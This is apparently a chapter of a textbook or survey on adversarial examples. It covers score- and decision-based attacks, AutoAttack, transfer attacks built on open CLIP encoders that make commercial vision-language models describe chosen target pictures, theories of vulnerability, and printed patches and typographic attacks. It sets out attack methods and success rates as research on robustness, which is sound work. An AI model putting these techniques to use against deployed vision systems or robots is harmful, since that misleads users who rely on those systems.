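An attacker who can only query a model can still estimate the gradient. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly and measure how much the probability of the correct class changes. Doing this for every value takes thousands of queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and more than 150,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Practical attacks of this kind, known as score-based attacks, use fewer queries by changing many values at once and keeping the changes that help.

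A decision-based attack needs only the model's final answer. It can start with a picture that the model gets wrong, such as a heavily altered version of the original. The attacker moves this picture towards the original in small steps and undoes any step that makes the answer correct again. The final picture is close to the original, but the model still gets it wrong. Such attacks take many queries, which the company that runs the model can notice or limit.

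Attacks without gradients are also useful against models whose gradients are available but uninformative. A network can be so confident in the correct class that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and fails, even if a small change would fool the network. A researcher who uses only that attack will overestimate the network's robust accuracy.

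Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, in 2020 to catch such cases without tuning by hand. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss built from the gaps between class scores, which keeps a usable gradient when the network is very confident. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the picture into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries to the model, altering square patches at random and keeping the alterations that help. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Almost every published defence that Croce and Hein tested was less robust than its designers had reported.

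RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for example on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Before it existed, researchers often compared defences using attacks of different strengths. An attack designed for a specific defence may fool the model more often than AutoAttack does, so the ranking's figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

### One change for many images

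In the linear example, the worst change depends only on the signs of the weights and not on the image, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to any image. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, but an attacker can look for a single change that raises the average loss over a large collection of images and then add it to new ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains that this is possible because the direction of a change matters more than the exact point where it starts.

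A single change applied to all images is usually weaker than one computed for each image. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried an approach between the two, training a small network that takes two pictures and produces a change meant to make vision-language models describe the first as the second. On kinds of object included in its training data, its changes succeeded 53.4% of the time against six open vision-language models. A gradient attack with 300 steps per picture succeeded 61.6% of the time but took about 150 times as much computation.

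The network had therefore learned something about harmful changes that applied across pictures. But its success rate fell to 40.8% on new kinds of object and to 19.9% on photographs from a different collection, where the gradient attack still reached 43.0%.

### Why a change carries over to another model

A change computed on one model can transfer to another even if it only partly matches the second model's gradient. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but only 60% of them have the same sign as in the first. Then 60% of the changes push its score in the direction the attacker wants, and 40% push it the other way. The net effect is 20% of 1.93, or about 0.39, which is still 11 times the typical effect of random noise.

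*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* suggests that networks trained on the same task agree in this way because they learn similar functions. In one test, the researchers averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random starting weights. Changes computed on one network raised the error rate of the whole group to 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for changes computed on all twelve. In another test, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, their outputs matched 84.6% of the time.

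Transfer is much weaker between less similar networks. The ten-step attack that fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images fooled three other convolutional networks on 17.7% to 36.5% of them, and four vision transformers on only 7.5% to 15.7%. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 far less often but fooled all seven other networks more often. Wang, Ge and colleagues also tested methods built for transfer. A simple one, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, fooled the other networks on 14.5% to 57.9% of images, and one of the later methods fooled them on 46.3% to 84.6%.

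A long attack can overfit to the model it runs on, much as a classifier can overfit to its training images. Shahgir and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave their small network four times as many weights. The larger network did better against the models used to train it but worse against the target models.

### Image encoders as the shared part

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A connecting layer passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. If the encoder turns an altered picture of a butterfly into nearly the same numbers as a picture of a man asleep among cats, the language model will probably describe the man and the cats.

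An attacker may therefore be able to ignore the language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, computed changes using only the encoders of four open models, which held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's weights. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, at least 93% of their untargeted attacks led to a description that no longer matched the original picture. Attacks meant to make a model describe a particular other picture succeeded much less often, from 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision, with pairs of pictures chosen at random.

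An attacker can't directly use a closed model's encoder, so the attack depends on open encoders being similar enough. Many vision-language models use encoders from the CLIP family or ones trained in a similar way. CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give each picture numbers close to those for its caption. Encoders trained this way may respond to the same features even if their weights differ. The attacker looks for a change that brings the altered picture close to the target picture in several open encoders at once, since such a change is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one encoder.

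In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar some of these encoders are by feeding each one 1,000 captioned pictures and comparing which pictures ended up close together. CLIP encoders matched the encoders of two open vision-language models most closely in layers somewhat before the last. Earlier attacks had used the last layer. In a reduced version of their attack, using several late layers of the image encoders raised average success on six models from 60.7% to 71.2%. The full attack reached 81.4% with three open encoders and as little as 60.0% with fewer.

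These results fit the idea that similar encoders make transfer easier, but the researchers concede that their similarity measure can't guarantee transfer. Outsiders also can't measure similarity on a company's closed model. Similarity can't fully explain transfer either, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found this asymmetry in models that match pictures with captions. Changes computed on one CLIP model fooled another CLIP model about 84% of the time, but fooled ALBEF, which has a different design, only 32% to 50% of the time.

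### Attacks on commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested their attack on ten recent models that they class as frontier commercial systems. Some of these, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, and others, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are smaller, cheaper versions in their families. They paired 1,000 pictures with 1,000 random target photographs, computed the changes on three open CLIP encoders, and sent nothing to the ten models until the altered pictures were finished. Each picture took about four minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card.

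At a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate across the ten models was 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for a Grok model. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably protect them. The researchers also tried smaller budgets on six of the models, where the average success rate was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

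Judging whether such an attack has worked is harder than with a classifier, because the model answers in free text. Nie and colleagues had each model describe the altered picture and the target picture. Another language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with instructions to ignore fine detail and be lenient about partial matches. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 0.5.

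The judge isn't given the pictures, so it can't check whether a description is accurate. It may also accept a description that mixes the original image with the target. When the original was a toy fire engine and the target showed geese, several models described geese or ducks next to a brightly coloured dock or boat. Some called the altered images surreal or distorted, which suggests that they had detected traces of the manipulation. An attack may therefore count as a success even if the answer includes some of the original content or describes the image as odd.

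The measure can also miss harm. Gemma 3 described one altered picture, which was meant to look like a marina, as a busy city street. This counts as a failed attack even if the original picture showed no street.

A second experiment avoided the problem by asking questions about the original pictures and checking the replies against known answers. The attack lowered the average accuracy of six models from 60.7% to 16.1%, so the altered pictures disrupted more than the wording of a caption.

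In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report an attack with success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying these models beforehand. Using 121 queries per picture to find the regions that most affected the target model's descriptions added only four to six percentage points. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted a similarity of 0.3 as success, which makes their rates look higher than those measured with a threshold of 0.5. They found 93.7% agreement between an automatic judge and human assessments of 300 samples.

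Differences in set-up can affect the success rate more than the threshold does. Nie and colleagues found that M-Attack, an older method, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.8% of cases. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a different set of encoders and only 100 pairs of pictures, and got 9% even though their threshold was more lenient. Small differences in success rates between papers therefore mean little.

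Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They attacked six commercial models and then, in August 2026, five more recent ones, using the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. The average success rate was 75.0% on the first group and 66.7% on the second. In November, Shahgir and colleagues reported results for still newer models. They used their small network's output as the starting point for a gradient attack on five open encoders. All the rates below are for a budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.5.

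| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 80.9% |
| Jia and colleagues, first group | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, second group | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72.1% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% |

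The rates fall towards the bottom of the table, but the attacks and pictures differ between papers, so the table doesn't show that newer models are generally harder to fool. The two middle rows allow a fairer comparison because the attack and pictures were the same. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were somewhat harder to fool than the older ones, and Google's was slightly easier.

The attack's success also depends on the pictures. When Shahgir and colleagues switched to photographs from ObjectNet, a different collection, average success on the three commercial models they tested fell from 53.2% to 34.3%. Reducing the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 also lowered the success rate of a version that used three encoders, from 69.0% to 25.4% on six open models.

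The 36.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol is good evidence that this attack transfers less well to that model than to the other two, but weak evidence that the model is robust. The vision transformers in the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues resisted almost all the changes computed on ResNet-50 with the plain ten-step attack, but other attacks computed on the same network fooled them far more often. OpenAI's image encoder may just differ more from the open ones.

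Processing a picture before the model receives it makes the attack less successful. Jia and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of pictures on each model in their first group. The attack's average success rate was 85.5% without processing, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A neural network designed to clean up altered pictures lowered the rate to 58.7%.

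## Why small image changes fool models

The linear argument explains how thousands of tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a score, but not why a trained network gives weight to patterns that people can hardly see. Those patterns may help to predict the label, in which case they are cues and relying on them is a shortcut. Other explanations start from how a network stores information, or from the shape of the set of images it assigns to each class.

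### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard datasets are full of such patterns. Networks learn them as they would any other cue, whether or not people can see them. The researchers call a pattern a feature and treat it as a function $f$ that gives every image $x$ a number. For a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they scale each feature so that it averages zero over the data, and then define two properties:

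$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A feature with the left-hand property is useful because it tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The right-hand property means the feature stays useful even after an attacker makes the worst change allowed by $\Delta(x)$ to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but lacks the right-hand property. Suppose $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.5 on ordinary images and an attacker can lower it by 0.8. The average under attack is then −0.3, so the feature now points to the wrong label.

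### The relabelling experiment

To test whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled to people.

1. They took each training image in CIFAR-10 and picked a target class for it.
2. They computed a tiny change that made a standard ResNet-50 give the target class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so that what was plainly a dog might now have the label "frog".
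4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

When the target classes were picked at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The changes therefore exploited more than quirks of the first network, because quirks alone would have taught the new one nothing useful about ordinary images.

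In a stricter version, each class had a fixed target, so every dog was labelled "frog". A dog's shape predicted "frog" throughout training, and a network that relied on shape would get every test image wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the stricter one.

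The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Networks that learn from similar data probably pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that alters those features will fool many of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Attacks computed on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The random-target result is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. An attack may leave a faint trace of something people could see if it were stronger, such as extra blue for a plane. When the labels are random, the rest of the image is unrelated to the label, so a network can learn from the trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images but only 6.8% after training on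 the fixed-target ones, which is worse than guessing. These traces therefore don't seem to explain the fixed-target result.

A network can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A second network, trained only on these images with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels had passed on what the first network had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but see it as support for their view. If the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green, the label passes on a real link between green and frogs. If the first network had relied on useless features,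 its labels could not have taught the second network anything useful.

### Adversarial examples without a useful pattern

A more serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. Besides lowering the attacked network's loss for the target class, Nakkiran's attack lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class:

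$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class, $y$ the correct class and $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ the other networks. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack, at a budget of 8/255:

| Result | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
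| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled set | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images mostly relied on the visible shapes and called dogs "frogs". It had learned almost nothing about ordinary images from the tiny changes.

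Nakkiran also found adversarial examples in a task that has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had wrong labels. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of the training images, including those with wrong labels, gave a different answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. One explanation is that fitting a mislabelled image among nearly identical, correctly labelled ones forces the output to change sharply over a short distance.

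Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor work as training data for a new one, which strengthens the link between these two properties.

Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, but an ordinary attack may find one more often than the other. Crawford and colleagues measured this by attacking a ResNet-50 and checking whether the outputs of four copies, trained from different random starting weights, also changed. If those outputs hardly changed, the example was probably what the researchers call an adversarial bug, a blind spot of one particular network. They set the cutoff at 5% of the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. By this measure, bugs made up 51.4% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 32.3%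 at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255.

At the usual limit on image changes for CIFAR-10, then, an ordinary attack almost always changes something that other copies of the network also respond to. This doesn't prove that the altered pattern is useful, because the copies could share a flaw. To support their measure, Crawford and colleagues confirmed that a new network learns very little from examples built not to transfer. Those examples were also fragile. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for about 86% of them, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still assigned the attacker's chosen class.

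Bugs also respond to a different remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, which is a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of bugs to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. Crawford and colleagues found that the method left the features about as easy to manipulate as before. Fixing the bugs did not make the network robust, as Ilyas and colleagues had predicted.

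### How useful the patterns are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that a pattern should be called useful if it helps with only one kind of training. They built image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then used them for ordinary training with labels and for three methods that learn without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images.

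On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the lowest scores were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks with the same design if their training methods differed. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they work only within one kind of training.

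This is a stricter standard than the 2019 definition, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. The low scores are therefore compatible with the relabelling experiment and with the idea that these patterns are cues. *Natural Jammers* (2026) adds that non-robust features can mislead standard networks on unaltered test images, and that robust networks classify some of these images better. A shortcut would be expected to fail this way occasionally, even without an attacker.

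Another part of the 2019 argument has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also altered the training images so that mainly the features used by a robust network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that the weakness lies in the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy was 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network used to make the altered images scored 61.6%. Li and colleagues measured 3.5% at 4/255 with AutoAttack.

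Li and colleagues conclude that the data can't be the only source of the weakness. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on their network at 8/255 still changed features that its copies shared. They think the network had built new non-robust features out of the supposedly robust data. If so, removing such features from the images isn't enough, because how the network processes an image also determines which features it uses.

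### Small effects on people

Several experiments found that the changes an attack makes slightly affect human judgement, which suggests that non-robust features are not meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes one in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer had given. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label well above chance. This shows that people can anticipate a machine's mistake, but not that they would make it themselves.

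In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people make the same mistakes as models. They altered images to fool ten networks at once, changing each pixel value by at most 32/255 of its range. They then flashed images for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two classes. People chose the wrong class more often with the altered images. Flipping the changes upside down before adding them to the images reduced the effect, so a general loss of image quality can't explain the result.

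In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2/255.

The effects on people are far smaller than the effects on networks, and a forced choice can reveal a faint preference in someone who would never call the picture a cat. Computing changes on many networks at once also favours patterns that the networks share and leaves out bugs. Despite these limits, the experiments suggest that at least some of the altered patterns carry information about the class that human vision also registers, though people give it much less weight than networks do.

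### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. A network can give each feature its own direction in this space. If a layer has as many dimensions as features, the directions can all be at right angles, so changing one feature doesn't affect the others. If it stores more features than it has dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. This usually works because most features are absent from any one image.

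When directions overlap, the value that the network reads for feature $j$ contains a contribution from every other active feature:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Here $h$ is the layer's list of numbers, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the image, $v_i$ is that feature's direction, a vector of length one, and the sum is the interference.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features, "cat", "dog" and "fence", in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. An image contains evidence of 0.6 for a cat and 0.5 for a dog, and no fence. The network reads 0.6 and 0.5 and answers "cat". An attacker now adds a trace of fence with a strength of 0.1. The readings become

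$$\text{cat: } 0.6 + 0.1\times(-0.6) = 0.54, \qquad \text{dog: } 0.5 + 0.1\times 0.8 = 0.58,$$

and the network answers "dog". The evidence for the cat and the dog hasn't changed. With a third dimension, the fence could have had a direction of its own and would have affected neither reading.

The best attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the "dog" and "cat" directions. That overlap is −1 for the cat, 1 for the dog and 1.4 for the fence, so the irrelevant feature is the most effective to change. In a large network, the effect can come from much smaller changes to many features. A hundred irrelevant features that each overlap by 0.05 and change by 0.02 also shift a reading by 0.1.

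The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If the three directions were evenly spaced at 120 degrees, adding a fence would lower the readings for cat and dog by the same amount, and the network would still classify the image as "cat".

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarer, so the researchers varied how often features appeared across 30 networks. More superposition generally went with greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against itself, reduced superposition.

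Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet-18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. For each version they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few active features. Reconstruction errors were smaller on the more robust versions, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition. An iterative attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts. The experiment shows that adversarial training changes how the network represents images, but it can't show that superposition made the network vulnerable.

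Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They trained networks on an artificial task in which the correct class was the one with the most total evidence, so they could recalculate the correct answer after every attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their changes to the inputs closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions score about 0).

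The researchers then put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they measured its effect on the eight classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the effect that the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, as many as there were classes. The two-dimensional layer is an extreme case, as it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 59%. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between classes in that layer can't be the whole explanation.

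*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while standard training dropped none at two of those levels. Storing fewer features made superposition less necessary.

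The design makes this result likely because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack of a given size could overwhelm a weak feature and barely affect a strong one. The network also had to reconstruct its input rather than predict a label, so none of its features was useful in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. The experiment shows how the two explanations could fit together, but not that they do in an image classifier.

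### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, including images no camera would produce. To sample this set for "cat", they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result still looks like noise to people. They then estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

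The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbour method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a space of dimension $d$, this ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for half of the points on a line, but for only one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions. Measuring a high dimension accurately this way takes an enormous number of samples, so the researchers treat their estimates for networks as lower bounds.

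In a standard network, a class region had a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, while natural images of one class had a ratio of about 10. The other method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. In a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a class region filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. In CLIP, the region for a string of gibberish was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

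Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must come close to every image. They support this with a model in which the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

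where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds one sixth on average. For CIFAR-10, this part is 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The other part adds distance if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in the directions it does have. In a simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

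Raising the dimension in this model causes the distance to fall, which shows why a class might come closer as its dimension grows. But the standard perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most $3{,}072\times(8/255)^2 \approx 3$, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is usually out of an attacker's reach. The model therefore doesn't produce adversarial examples at that budget.

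The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had class regions that had fewer dimensions and lay further from random noise. The participation ratio, which estimates the number of dimensions, was still about 250 for the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, it was as low as 80 for "deer", and some samples from the network's lowest-dimensional regions looked like recognisable animals. But a network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can become much more robust while its class regions keep more than a thousand dimensions.

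Nobody changed the dimension of these networks directly, so adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. The sampling method may also account for part of the link between dimension and distance. Sampling starts from noise and stops once the network is confident enough. If the class region lies close to the starting noise, the samples are still nearly pure noise, which varies about equally in every direction and so has a very high participation ratio.

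A region can also extend in every dimension and still be far from the images in the task. In Nakkiran's black-and-white task, a classifier that averages the pixels labels about half of all possible images "white". That half extends in all 3,072 dimensions, yet an all-black image is far from it. The ellipsoid model leaves out this case because it places the regions at random. A region's high dimension therefore can't be enough to make a network vulnerable, though it may occur alongside the cause.

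### Where the explanations agree and differ

The three explanations can describe the same network at different levels. A network may learn many faint patterns because they predict the label, but have too few dimensions to store them separately, so the patterns interfere with one another. If faint patterns are enough for the network to confidently label an image "cat", it will also give that label to a vast number of noise images that contain them, so the images it labels "cat" occupy a region with many dimensions.

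Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because the whole region of inputs they assign to each class shrinks. But a network that stopped relying on faint patterns would also accept fewer noise images, so the shrinkage is consistent with both explanations.

Whether an adversarial example exploits a shortcut depends on how the attacker finds it. Most of the examples that ordinary gradient attacks find on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, seem to exploit shortcuts, because the altered patterns help classify normal images but fail once an attacker separates them from the object. Nakkiran's examples are different, and removing misleading cues from the training data would not prevent them. The evidence comes mostly from small images and convolutional networks, so the share of examples that exploit shortcuts could differ in large vision-language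 models.

The explanations differ on what a new network can learn from an attack. In the toy case above, an attacker turns "cat" into "dog" by adding a trace of fence. A network trained on many such images would learn to associate fences with dogs, which wouldn't help it classify ordinary photographs. If all attacks used irrelevant features like this, the relabelling experiment should have failed. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes instead encode overlapping combinations of useful features, which a new network could learn from. This brings their account closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues.

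They also differ on transfer, which is when an attack made for one network fools another. Two networks can use the same features and still have different weak points. In the artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues used, attacks transferred 98% of the time when the training data led networks to arrange their features in the same way, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements varied. If shared useful features were enough to explain transfer, the rates should be similar for networks that had learned the task equally well.

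A direct test would change one suspected cause and hold the others fixed. If superposition is the main cause, giving an image classifier enough dimensions to store its features without overlap should make it robust. The extra dimensions should help little if the main cause is non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the label. Training a network to shrink its class regions should raise robust accuracy if Salvatore and colleagues are right. If non-robust features are the cause, this training should raise robust accuracy only when the network also stops using them.

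## Misleading cues that people can see in images

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can put a sticker or a handwritten note in a scene, or show the model an object in an unusual setting. No perturbation budget limits these changes, so researchers check that people still answer correctly. They also often compare each picture with a matching one that lacks the cue. If a model fails only when the cue is present, and gives the answer the cue suggests, the cue very likely caused the error. Researchers can rarely draw that conclusion about tiny pixel changes, because the pattern those changes alter is hard to name.

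### Printed patches

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects. A network trained on it has to learn which object the label probably refers to, and that is usually the most prominent one. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out to exploit this by computing a patch that stands out to the network more than any real object does. They used gradients to find the patch

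$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big],$$

where $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the picture $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a rotation or resizing $t$, and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. Averaging over many pictures, locations and transformations favours a patch that also works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

A patch covers few pixels but can change them completely. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.02, a change of 8/255 to every value moved the score by 1.93. A patch covering a tenth of a mid-grey picture can change 307 values by half the brightness range, which moves the score by $307 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \approx 3.07$.

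Brown and colleagues tested adversarial patches on five ImageNet networks, including some that an attacker had not used to compute the patch. In one test, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch lay next to the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, the researchers pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the patches. This control matters because "toaster" would be a defensible label for a scene that contains one.

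The patches had to be larger to fool a network the attacker had no access to, and a printed patch fooled an independent phone app only when it filled much of the view.

Recent work applies the idea to robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker places one natural-looking patch in the robot's view and tries to trigger a chosen action whenever the patch is visible. The attacker can't change the robot's instructions or the model's weights. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only a vision-language model's answers. Its review of earlier work found no patch attacks on large vision-language models, so there is much less evidence about patches for these models than for ImageNet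 classifiers.

### Written words

Text in a photograph often names what the photograph shows, as on packaging, shop fronts and road signs. Captions often repeat the same words, so learning to read helps a model match pictures with captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was using text in images to classify them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits him with proposing what are now called typographic attacks, which exploit this with misleading text.

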